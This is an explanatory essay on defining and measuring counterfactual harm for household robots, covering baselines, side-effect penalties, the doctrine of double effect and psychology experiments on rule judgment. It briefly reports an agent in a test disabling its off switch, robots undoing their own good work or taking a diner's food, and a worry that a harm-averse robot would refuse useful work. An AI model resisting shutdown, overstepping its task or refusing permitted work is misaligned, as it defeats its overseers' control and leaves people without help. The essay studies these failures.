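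An action is "strictly harmful" if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Fitting a new bracket is strictly harmful when a wedge is available, because the wedge works as often and causes less harm. This standard rules out only harm that brings no overall gain. An objective is strictly harmful if a robot that maximises it may choose a strictly harmful action.

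The theorems also assume that when the environment changes, the robot keeps the same options and serves a person with the same preferences, but the hidden conditions become more or less common or the actions start to work differently. They also require outcomes to matter enough that the best result of each action is better than the worst result of the others. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would violate this requirement.

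According to Theorem 3, if a robot maximises the person's own utility, some change of this kind will make that objective strictly harmful. To prove this, Richens and colleagues construct an environment in which the default and another action have equal expected utility and neither outcome is certain. The default causes no harm, since harm is measured against it, but the other action causes some because it sometimes turns out badly when the default would have turned out well. The robot may choose either action because their expected utilities are equal.

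The designer could fix this in the original house by scoring a shelf that falls from a new bracket lower than one that falls from a wedge. Theorem 4 shows why no such adjustment works everywhere.

Suppose the robot moves to a house where both methods still succeed 80% of the time. The plaster here crumbles only where the old bracket was already coming loose, so new brackets bring down only shelves that would have fallen anyway. Wedges lever the shelf off the wall 20% of the time, whether or not the old bracket was sound. Expected harm is now 0 for the new bracket and 0.1 for the wedge, but the adjusted score still favours the wedge. Retraining on another thousand evenings would not help, because the two success rates would be the same as before. If the designer reversed the adjustment, the robot would do well in this house but badly in the old one.

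The general proof works the same way. For any factual objective, Richens and colleagues construct two environments that have identical outcome rates, but which of two actions is more harmful differs between them. To avoid strict harm, the objective would have to rank the actions differently in each environment, which it cannot do because its averages depend only on the outcome rates.

By Theorem 2, a robot that maximises utility minus λ times harm never takes a strictly harmful action. If another action had at least as much utility and less harm, that action would score higher and the robot would choose it. But the robot has to calculate harm from a correct model of its current house. If it kept its model of the old house, it would go on using wedges too.

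Richens and colleagues also estimated how much benefit would be lost by choosing a dose to avoid harm, using a model of how the drug aripiprazole reduces psychiatric symptoms. Compared with the dose that works best on average, a slightly lower one cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. With harm aversion set to λ = 100, the recommended dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. These figures assume that the part of a patient's result unrelated to the drug would have been the same at any dose, which trial records cannot confirm.

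### How far the theorems reach

The theorems guarantee that a harmful environment exists, but not that a robot will ever encounter one. The two houses had to match in every outcome rate while differing in mechanism. If a change also alters the rates, retraining will at least detect the difference in rates.

Theorem 4 also applies only to robots that have to do something. An objective that always favours the default can never be strictly harmful, because the default has zero harm in every environment. A household robot that never touches anything would therefore meet the standard. The proof excludes this case by comparing two non-default actions with each other, or one of them with a random mixture of the other and the default.

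Nor do the theorems cover every rule. To follow "keep the shelf up", for example, the robot needs only to predict outcomes.

The theorems also assume the comparative account of harm, which has critics. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern have proposed a rival causal definition, and some statisticians would leave counterfactuals out of the definition. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) favours an "interventionist" definition, on which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. A randomised trial can measure this difference directly. By this definition neither the wedge nor the new bracket is harmful, since both raise the shelf's chance of staying up from 50% to 80%. A household that cares about the ten shelves the robot brought down would find this definition inadequate.

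Sawant and Stensrud object to counterfactual harm because it can rank options in a circle. They imagine three options for latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), one patient in six | Latent tuberculosis (4), five in six |
| Strong antibiotics | Highly resistant tuberculosis (2), half | Cure with side effects (5), half |
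| Weak antibiotics | Less resistant tuberculosis (3), five in six | Cure without side effects (6), one in six |

No matter how each patient's outcomes under the three options are linked, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment is at least as likely to help as to harm would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment.

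Sawant and Stensrud put this down to counting patients without weighing how much better or worse off they are. The circle also depends on changing the baseline at each step. Richens and colleagues propose comparing every option with one fixed default. A robot that does this gives each option a single score, and ranking options by score cannot produce a circle.

Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil raised another objection, based on Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. A decision-maker gets one point for choosing the 1/6 gun when only that gun would have spared the player, and half a point for choosing the 1/7 gun when only that one would have. If the guns fire independently, choosing the 1/6 gun earns an average of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 points. Choosing the 1/7 gun earns half of 1/6 × 6/7, which is 3/42, so the decision-maker picks the gun more likely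 to kill.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same choice, with the same probabilities, can be reasonable in another setting. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would commit no new crime if a judge released them, and 6/7 would commit none under cash bail. Bail prevents some people from reoffending but causes others to, and a judge may give more weight to the harm that the state's coercion causes. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences weighing harm this way satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as they are defined over what would have happened as well as what did happen.

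Consistent preferences can still lead to bad decisions. If a shelf that stays up is worth one point, leaving a shelf alone scores 0.5 and fitting a new bracket scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. If λ is above 3, a robot without wedges will leave every shelf alone, and 50 in 100 will fall instead of 20. Setting λ means deciding how many shelves the robot must save for each one it brings down.

### Acting without an exact causal model

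Robots seldom have an exact causal model of where they work. Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the harm instead, which can be calculated from the outcome rates alone. A robot that does this never accepts more harm for a given benefit than its owner allows. But the bound is 0.2 for both wedges and new brackets, so the robot can no longer tell which is safer. If λ is above 1.5, it will use neither.

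Some counterfactual penalties avoid this difficulty. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers a judge who may be too lenient or too harsh. One penalty applies when the judge releases someone who then commits a crime that a stricter decision would have prevented. It depends on two outcomes, and nobody can observe both. Another applies when the judge detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble. It depends only on what would have happened after release, which researchers can estimate from records of similar people whom judges released.

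The robot's equivalent would be "do not work on shelves that would have stayed up anyway". The robot can learn how common such shelves are by leaving some alone. According to Koch and colleagues, data can always determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if that utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. With only two options, such a utility leads to the same choices as some factual utility, so the robot could use the factual one instead.

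If a penalty does depend on both outcomes, designers can assume a link between them. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) do this in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* for programs that learn to make a series of decisions from rewards. They illustrate the aim with four imaginary patients who can each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Operating only at the first point lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

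For each recorded decision, the method estimates the probability that the chosen action led to a worse outcome than a reference action would have. It subtracts a multiple of this harm rate from each recorded outcome, then runs a standard learning algorithm on the adjusted records.

The estimate depends on the correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. Because ρ cannot be estimated from data, Li and colleagues recommend trying several values, and the estimate can vary widely between them. If one action is better by a point on average, and the outcomes of both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of two points, their formula gives a harm rate of 36% when ρ is 0 and 13% when ρ is 0.9. The rate shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1.

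Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. A program that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. The harm-aware programs lowered the harm rate to between 0.065 and 0.130, depending on ρ and the size of the penalty. Their average outcomes were between 4.90 and 5.70, 6% to 19% lower than that of the program that ignored harm. Both kinds of program did better than the treatment decisions in the records, which had an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383.

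The harm rates in this test are estimates, not counts of patients who would have done better on another treatment. Li and colleagues also report the same harm rate of 0.268 for the ordinary program at all three values of ρ they tried, although their formula depends on ρ. That makes it hard to judge how much of the improvement is real.

Robot designers have an advantage over doctors here because they can use simulators. A designer who controls the hidden conditions can run the same simulated evening twice, once with a new bracket and once with the shelf left alone, and count the harm directly. The count will be right for a real hallway only if real plaster fails for the same reasons as the simulated plaster.

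Testing a finished robot from the outside has a similar limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an observer cannot tell from an AI system's behaviour alone how much harm its internal model attributes to its own actions. The observer can only estimate a range for the amount, even if the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the setting where the system learned. A household that sees its robot choose the wedge every time therefore cannot tell whether the robot expects a new bracket to cause damage or favours wedges for some other reason.

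## What should the robot's action be compared with?

Every harm figure for the shelf compared the robot's action with a default, which was to leave the shelf alone. Suppose the household has asked the robot to fit a new bracket, but the robot does nothing and the shelf falls. The robot caused no damage compared with leaving the shelf alone, because that is what it did, but it probably caused damage compared with fitting the bracket, since four out of five shelves with new brackets stay up. Better cameras or a better world model would not settle whether the robot caused damage, because the answer depends on which default somebody chooses.

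Researchers have used or suggested four baselines: the state of the house when the robot started, what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start, what would have happened if it had done nothing at this step, and what a competent person would have done.

### Leaving things as the robot found them

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to build Isaac Asimov's fictional ban on robots injuring people into a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In one of their examples, a software robot that has to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They had the user list conditions that the planner must protect, in one of two ways, rather than trying to define harm in general.

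If the user marks a condition "dont-disturb" and it holds when the robot receives its order, it must still hold after every action in the plan. If the user marks it "restore", it only has to hold again at the end, and the robot may leave it unmet if the order requires that. In the hallway, "the vase is intact" would be a dont-disturb condition and "the study door is closed" a restore condition. An order to clear the hallway would override the condition on the door but not the one on the vase.

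Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks whether any of its effects would violate a dont-disturb condition. If one would, the planner can still add the action if the effect was already true at the start, if it can arrange the circumstances so that the effect does not occur, or if it can satisfy the condition in another way, such as by copying files to tape before deleting them. Otherwise it has to look for a different action.

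Both conditions use the starting state as the baseline, so the robot doesn't have to repair what was already broken. This works in Weld and Etzioni's planner because they assume that nothing changes unless the robot changes it, which makes the starting state the same as the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. In a house, draughts and people also change things, so the two states can differ.

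### A vase and a plate of sushi

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that needs no list of protected conditions. At each step, the robot's reward falls by β times the "deviation" of the current state s from a baseline state b. They propose measuring deviation by how much harder it has become to reach other states:

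d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(0, R(b; x) − R(s; x))

The sum runs over all |S| states x. In a deterministic environment, R(s; x) is γⁿ, where n is the smallest number of steps from s to x and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. R is zero if the robot can never get from s to x. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline state, would be the same for both.

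Two of their tests use a conveyor belt. In one, a vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the robot earns a reward for taking it off. In the other, the belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry diner while the robot is on its way somewhere else.

In a simplified version, the vase is on the belt, off the belt or broken. The robot can lift it off or put it back in one step, and a vase left on the belt for a step breaks. Let γ be 0.9. After lifting the vase off, the robot can reach "on the belt" in one step (0.9) and "broken" in two (0.81). If the baseline is a broken vase, the only loss is that "broken" is less reachable (0.81 instead of 1), so the deviation is (1 − 0.81) / 3, or about 0.06. If the vase breaks and the baseline is the starting state, the robot can no longer reach "on the belt" (1 in the baseline) or "off the belt" (0.9 in the baseline), so the deviation is 1.9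 / 3, or about 0.63. The sushi has the same three states, with "eaten" in place of "broken", so the same arithmetic applies.

| Baseline | Vase lifted off | Vase breaks | Sushi taken off | Diner eats sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Doing nothing from the start | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Doing nothing at this step | 0.06, once only | 0 | 0.06, once only | 0 |
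| What a competent person would do | 0 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to save the vase, but it has the same reason to take away the diner's food. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "interference" for preventing changes that the robot didn't cause. In their sushi test, the robot could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the plate. A robot with no penalty usually left the plate alone, but robots with the relative reachability penalty and this baseline took the sushi off the belt.

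If the baseline is doing nothing from the start, the diner gets the sushi, but the robot has an incentive to let the vase break. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot is penalized 0.06 for every step the vase stays whole, which adds up to about 1.27 over 20 steps. If the robot collects its reward for lifting the vase off the belt and then puts it back, the total penalty is only about 0.10. Krakovna and colleagues also observed this behaviour, which they call offsetting because the robot undoes its own good work to return to the baseline. It disappeared when they set γ to 1 and counted only lost options, because lifting the vase off is reversible and so carries no penalty under those settings.

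Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes the incentive to put the vase back. The robot is penalized once for lifting the vase, and waiting afterwards adds no penalty because it is the same as doing nothing. However, a vase that the robot has just put back on the belt is still intact, so comparing the two states at that moment would miss the later damage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project what would happen after each choice if the robot then stayed idle, and compare the results over time. In the simplified example, the penalty for putting the vase back is then about 0.57. With this baseline, their robots passed both conveyor-belt tests.

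The robot needed only two predictions to compute that baseline, one for acting and one for waiting, because the experiments gave it a perfect model of a world with no hidden randomness.

Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot driving a car along a winding road. If the robot did nothing at any moment, the car would crash, so penalizing it only for outcomes worse than a crash would not discourage it from spilling coffee in the car. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but that amounts to asking what a competent driver would do, and they note that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task.

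In the table, only that last baseline leads to different verdicts on the vase and the sushi. The two cases have the same structure, since in both an object will be gone if nobody lifts it off the belt. To tell the cases apart, somebody has to add that people want vases kept and sushi eaten.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the robot could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

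penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The robot divides this penalty by the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies the result by a weight λ and subtracts that from its task reward. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to display flowers, reach the charger and clear the hallway. If the robot waits, it could score 10, 6 and 4 on them. If it drags a box and breaks the vase, it could score 0, 6 and 5. The penalty is 10 + 0 + 1 = 11, and dividing it by 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 gives 0.55. With λ = 0.67, the weight used in most of the experiments, dragging the box reduces the robot's reward by 0.37.

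Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, so none of them described a side effect. The robot still passed all five of their small grid-world tests, which included leaving a crate where it could still be moved and not bumping into a person. In the crate test, five random goals were enough. Their explanation is that a robot that can achieve one goal can usually achieve others too. For example, a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases.

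Their penalty counts gains as well as losses. A robot that expects people to switch it off could pursue almost any goal better by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In the tests, the version that counted only losses did disable the switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains also penalizes the robot for desirable changes.

This penalty cannot distinguish new brackets from wedges if the auxiliary goals depend only on whether the shelf stays up, because each Q value is an average over possible outcomes.

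The weight λ also has to be set. In these tests, the robot never finished its task when λ was above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the weight while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, though somebody still has to define which outcomes are undesirable.

### A default level of welfare

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) keep the causal model but replace the default action with a default level of welfare. On their definition, an action harms a person if she ends up below the default level and taking that action rather than some alternative caused her to have this outcome rather than a better one.

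"Caused" here means actual causation, a technical term. Suppose the robot knocks the vase off its table a second before a draught would have blown it over. The vase would have broken even if the robot had kept still, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no damage. In a test for actual causation, we may hold other facts as they really were. The draught did not break the vase, which was already in pieces on the floor. If we hold that fact fixed, the vase survives when the robot keeps still, so the robot caused the breakage. Richens and colleagues consider a similar case, in which one thief robs a man just before another would have. They reach the same verdict by leaving out the first theft's effect on the second thief.

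The amount of harm is the gap between the person's actual welfare and either the default level or the better outcome, whichever is lower. Beckers and colleagues apply this definition to a driverless car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. We can assign a welfare of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to the injury from the fence and 0 to the worse injury from a collision. If the default level is 1, the car harmed Bob by 0.5, even though it saved him from the worse injury. Beckers and colleagues also define a narrower category, "strict harm", which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified. Bob can reply that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him.

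*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, recalculates the harm done by the two treatments on which the shelf example is based. Applied to the shelves, its calculation would give a harm rate of 16 in 100 for wedges and 20 in 100 for new brackets, instead of 0 and 10. The paper compares each method with every alternative, and a new bracket would have held 16 of the 20 shelves that fall after the robot fits a wedge. It also counts all 20 shelves that new brackets bring down, including those that would have fallen anyway, because the new bracket caused each fall.

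One objection to using no treatment as the default is that a doctor who treated nobody would then count as harming nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that people usually describe a medicine's harm by comparing it with a placebo. When a drug works less well than another for some patients, doctors call it less effective for them, not harmful.

### Harm through inaction

Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction. The baselines of doing nothing cannot enforce this, because a robot that does nothing always matches them and is never penalized. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their conditions to other people's actions, so that the robot would stop Sam from breaking things and clean up after him. They expected users to find such a robot extremely annoying. It would not know what Sam was trying to do or when he had finished, and it might refuse useful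 work to keep checking for dangers it could prevent.

Few people think that every failure to help is a harm. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, she fails to benefit him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she harms him by not handing them over. Richens and colleagues distinguish these cases by changing the default action, since Alice is obliged to hand over the clubs only in the second case. Beckers and colleagues instead change the default level of welfare. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where the waiter can expect one, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

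The two groups disagree when a failure to act combines with somebody else's wrongdoing. In an example that Richens and colleagues use against the rival definition, a soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The officer does not try, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

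The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But the test for actual causation allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue attempt would then succeed, because the second sharpshooter shoots only if there is no attempt. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Lowering the default level of welfare to avoid this result would also imply that the sharpshooter who killed the soldier did not harm him. Richens and colleagues conclude that causing a bad outcome, in this technical sense, is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

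In the journal version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues answered a companion example instead. A man keeps his golf clubs, and a thief robs his friend. She would not have dared to do so if the friend had been holding a club. Beckers and colleagues accept that keeping the clubs harmed the friend, and deny that this is absurd. They use "harm" in a morally neutral sense, in which a forest fire can cause harm without being blamed for it. They think Richens and colleagues confuse harm with blame.

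That reply could cover the officer as well, but it makes the definition awkward as a rule for robots. If a robot stayed in the kitchen when its presence in the hallway would have scared off a burglar, it would have broken the rule "do no harm". The household would need another rule about which harms count against the robot, and that rule would have to mention the robot's duties.

Beckers and colleagues fairly object in return that if a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, the doctor clearly harmed her. Yet the harm counts as zero if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues say that the right default for this question is no treatment, and that whoever asks about harm has to specify the default. Beckers and colleagues reply that this doesn't answer the original question of whether the action caused harm.

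### Means and side effects

A fixed baseline still leaves some cases open. Richens and colleagues describe two with the same causal structure. In one, a thief steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents a better thief from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Many people think that the thief harmed Bob and Alice did not, although both left him better off than he would otherwise have been. Richens and colleagues get these verdicts by ignoring the thief's effect on the better thief but counting Alice's effect on the torturer. They justify counting the latter by citing Alice's reason for shooting, which the causal model does not include.

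The doctrine of double effect, an old moral principle, permits some actions that have a bad side effect but forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. *The HERA Approach to Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes software that applies the principle to a causal model of the robot's options. The principle permits an action only if the action is not wrong in itself, the robot intends something good and nothing bad, no bad effect is a means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad.

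Suppose a toddler is heading for the stairs. The robot could push a box across the top step, breaking a vase on the way, or it could smash the vase so that the noise makes the child stop. Both plans break the vase and keep the child safe. To find out whether the breakage is a means, the software keeps the robot's action the same, changes the vase in the model from broken to intact, and checks whether the child is still safe. In the first plan, the box blocks the stairs even if the vase is intact, so the breakage is a side effect. In the second, the child keeps walking if the vase doesn't break, so the breakage is a means. Because the test changes an effect of the action and keeps the action fixed, it requires a world model that lets the designer edit the state partway through, not just choose the robot's next action.

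Judging a whole plan is harder, as Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel showed in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019). If two steps of a plan would each break the vase, it still breaks when either one is removed, so a step-by-step test doesn't identify either as the cause. The program has to consider removing every combination of steps, and a plan with 20 steps has more than a million. The paper proves that checking a plan against "do no harm" or double effect is co-NP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Checking only whether a plan contains a forbidden kind of action is quick, but checking that no other plan would lead to a better result is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be harder still. A household plan of six or seven steps has few enough combinations to try them all.

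### Who chooses the baseline?

A world model can predict what would have happened under any baseline that somebody specifies. If the baseline is what a competent person would do, the model can also help predict that, provided the robot has learned from records how people usually behave. For example, a robot could learn that American diners tip. But usual behaviour is not always acceptable. If the last three cleaners each chipped the vase, a robot that used their behaviour as its baseline could chip it too.

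The choice of baseline matters less often than these examples suggest. If the vase stands on a solid table in a quiet hallway, it is intact at the start and would stay intact if the robot did nothing or if a careful person moved the boxes. A robot that breaks it has caused damage by all four baselines. The baselines lead to different judgments when something else is already changing the situation, as the belt does, or when somebody is relying on the robot to act.

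In those cases the household has to decide what it expects of the robot, and it may want different baselines for different rules. For "leave the hallway as you found it", the natural baseline is the starting state. For "do not cause damage", it is doing nothing at this step, if that is safe. If the family asks the robot to watch the baby, they will compare it with a competent babysitter, and a robot that stood still while the baby crawled towards the stairs would have failed.

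## Do people use counterfactuals when they judge rule-breaking?

The household that chooses a baseline for its robot also judges whether the robot kept the rules. People make such judgments every day, and they rarely work through a causal model first. If they can do it without asking what would otherwise have happened, perhaps a robot can too. Psychologists have tested parts of this argument by giving people a rule and a series of cases that differ in one feature at a time.

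### Wording and purpose

Hart and Fuller disagreed about whether anyone can apply a rule without considering its purpose, and experimental philosophers have since tested the question on volunteers. In one experiment, 272 people read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one ran around barking and annoyed the customers. Of these participants, 97% thought a customer who brought in another badly behaved dog had broken the rule, and 7% thought so of a customer with a goldfish. They were divided over a guide dog, which 48% considered a violation.

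The same researchers gave 200 volunteers four rules, including the bans on vehicles in the park and sleeping in the station, and a ban on shoes in a house, meant to keep the floor clean. Participants said a rule was violated about 62% of the time when a case broke only its wording, such as wearing brand new shoes indoors, and 22% of the time when a case broke only its purpose, such as walking in with muddy bare feet. Wording therefore affected their judgments more than purpose did, but purpose also mattered.

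A small change in the questions can shift this balance. In a later experiment, 364 people rated both kinds of case on a scale from 1 to 7. When the researchers did not ask about blame, both kinds scored about 3.5. When they also asked whether the person deserved blame, cases that broke only the wording rose to 4.6, while the others stayed at 3.5. The researchers think that people who have already expressed blame in one answer treat the question about the rule as a separate matter. In other experiments on written rules and laws, time pressure had the opposite effect. People who had to answer quickly departed further from the literal meaning, which suggests that moral reactions to a case do not depend on slow calculation.

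People rely more on a rule's wording when they have legal training or need to agree with others. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports studies with 5,794 participants in total, including a survey experiment across 15 countries. Participants mostly relied on a rule's wording, and legal experts did so more than laypeople. In a two-player game, participants kept closer to the literal meaning when they had an incentive to match a partner they could not communicate with. A robot serving a family that disagrees about what counts as "disturbing" has a similar reason to follow the wording. Katz found another advantage of following the wording. In studies of 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, sympathy for one side swayed participants less when they were told to follow a law's plain meaning.

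In the shoe and park experiments, participants learned from the stories whether the floor got dirty or the visitors were in danger. To judge by the rule's purpose, they had to consider an effect, but they did not have to predict it or work out whether the floor would have got dirty anyway. These experiments are evidence that people look beyond a rule's words, but not that they use counterfactuals to do so.

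### Where the ball would have gone

Some rules in sport require a comparison. A footballer who deflects a shot into his own net has scored an own goal only if the shot was not already on target. In American football, a defender may not illegally stop a receiver from attempting a catch, but the rule does not apply if the referee thinks nobody could have caught the pass. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, in *Eye-tracking causality*, argue that people judge physical causes in the same way, and give a formula for it:

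P(C → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C))

Here e is what happened, S is the physical information about the event, and e′ is what would have happened without the possible cause C. To estimate this probability, a computer removes C from a physics simulation and runs the rest many times with a little random noise. If the ball actually went through a gate but misses it in 80 of 100 runs without C, the estimated probability that C made the difference is 0.8. The noise starts only when C would have hit the ball, so every run is identical until then.

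In the experiment, people watched 18 clips in which ball A hit ball B, which then went through a gate or missed it. One group of ten judged whether B would have gone through without A. A second group of ten judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it, and a third judged only how clearly B had gone through or missed. The more certain the first group was that the outcome would have been different without A, the more strongly the second group agreed that A was the cause (a correlation of 0.92). How narrowly B went through or missed had no detectable effect on the second group's ratings.

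The researchers also tracked people's eyes. Before the balls collided, 23% of the second group's eye movements went to the path B would have taken without A, although nobody had mentioned that path to them. This compares with 22% in the first group and 6% in the third.

Since the balls had not yet collided, people making these looks were, strictly speaking, predicting a possible future. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge this but say that people knew which question was coming and gathered the information for the comparison while they could. Everyone also saw each clip twice, so they knew what A would do by the second viewing, though the analysis pooled both viewings. A robot could prepare in the same way. Before dragging a box, it could predict what would happen if it left the box alone, and keep that prediction in case something breaks.

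Imagining the cause removed does not always show whether it mattered, because the outcome may have a backup cause, like the draught that was about to blow over the vase when the robot knocked it down. Gerstenberg, in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, tested the model on clips with several possible causes, and it fitted people's judgments better than a rule of thumb based only on what actually happened. MIT CSAIL's *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgment* reports that people's ratings depended on whether a ball made a difference to the outcome, affected how it came about, and was sufficient to produce it. The robot affected how the vase broke but not whether it broke, which may be why people would still blame the robot.

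Nobody in these experiments judged a rule violation, so the results apply most directly to rules that contain the word "cause". People in the third group, who only had to report the outcome, seldom looked at the path without A. The same person might therefore compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise when judging "do not cause damage", but not when judging "keep the vase in one piece".

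### Jumping the queue

People also have to decide when someone may break a rule. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied this with the rule against jumping a queue. They collected answers from 301 people who passed attention checks, about 25 scenarios at a deli, an airport and a bathroom. The researchers expected people to let a customer who had dropped his spoon go straight to the counter for another, but to make someone who wanted a soda wait, even if serving it took no longer than pouring a glass of tap water.

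Participants also estimated how long each queue-jumper would delay the others, how much the jumper would gain and what would happen if people could always jump the queue for that reason. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a study of the same rule, with 403 participants, that varied how badly off the person would be if she had to wait. In one scenario, a diabetic urgently needed sugar. Her case for going first depends on how much worse off she would be if she waited. But someone who had learned that medical emergencies come first would reach the same verdict without imagining the wait.

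Awad and colleagues propose that fast thinking applies the rule and slow thinking finds the exceptions, either by weighing outcomes or by asking what everyone could agree to. This seems to conflict with the finding that hurried people depart further from a rule's wording. However, whether someone broke a rule and whether it was fine to break it are separate questions, since a person can answer yes to both. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in a summary of the journal version, report that a model with this structure predicted people's judgments better than standard machine learning did. This doesn't show that people go through the same steps as the model.

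### What if everyone did that?

One way to find exceptions is to ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, which psychologists call universalisation. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested it with a story about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches far more fish. A few people can use it without harm, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use it and knows nobody else will.

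John's fishing will hurt nobody, so a forecast of its effects gives no reason to object. Yet only 44% of participants found his plan acceptable when all the others wanted the hook but had decided against it, compared with 76% when none of them was interested in it. People may have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a norm against the hook. To test this, the researchers kept the restraint the same and changed only what would happen to the fish. John's plan was acceptable to 93% of participants if no number of hooks could harm the fish, and to 51% if more than five would wipe them out.

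The proposed calculation compares two imaginary worlds:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is everyone's total welfare if nobody uses the hook, and U(n) is total welfare if all n people who want to use it do so. τ sets how strongly the difference between them affects the judgment, and β sets how lenient people are when there is no difference. With τ = 2 and β = −1, for example, the chance of approval is 73% if letting all n people use the hook would not change total welfare, and 27% if it would lower total welfare by one unit.

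Many participants did not reason like this. When each of 350 people judged six versions with different numbers of interested fishermen, 55% always accepted John's plan and 18% always rejected it. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people became large enough to destroy the fish.

Universalisation also seems to help explain judgments about queues. *Flexibility in Moral Cognition* describes a video game whose characters sometimes have to queue for water. *When it's not out of line to get out of line* uses a similar virtual world and models these judgments by simulating every character leaving the queue and heading straight for the water. *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles* combines universalisation with thinking about what a queue is for and with "virtual bargaining", which means imagining what the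 people involved would agree to.

This kind of reasoning is counterfactual because it concerns things that people know will not happen. It needs only a model that can predict how a crowd would behave under a different policy, whereas the question about the broken vase required working out the hidden causes of a particular event. For robots, the imagined case may actually happen. One delivery robot waiting on a pavement gets in nobody's way, but if its manufacturer has sold 500 with the same software to the same neighbourhood, they will all wait there. The manufacturer can answer "what if everyone did that?" with an ordinary forecast.

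### Three-year-olds who object

In experiments by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, children of about three protested when a puppet played a newly learned game the wrong way, but according to many studies, mature counterfactual reasoning develops later. In the interview *Eye-Tracking Uncovers Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying High Level Human Judgments*, Gerstenberg said that if causal judgments require counterfactual simulation, it is puzzling that explicit counterfactual thinking develops late. He suggested that children may simulate alternatives implicitly well before they can answer questions about them.

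The hard part of counterfactual reasoning is keeping the rest of the situation fixed. Suppose two children run through the hallway in muddy shoes. If one had taken her shoes off, the other would still have dirtied the floor. But if you ask a child who knows only that clean feet leave clean floors, he will say the floor would have been clean.

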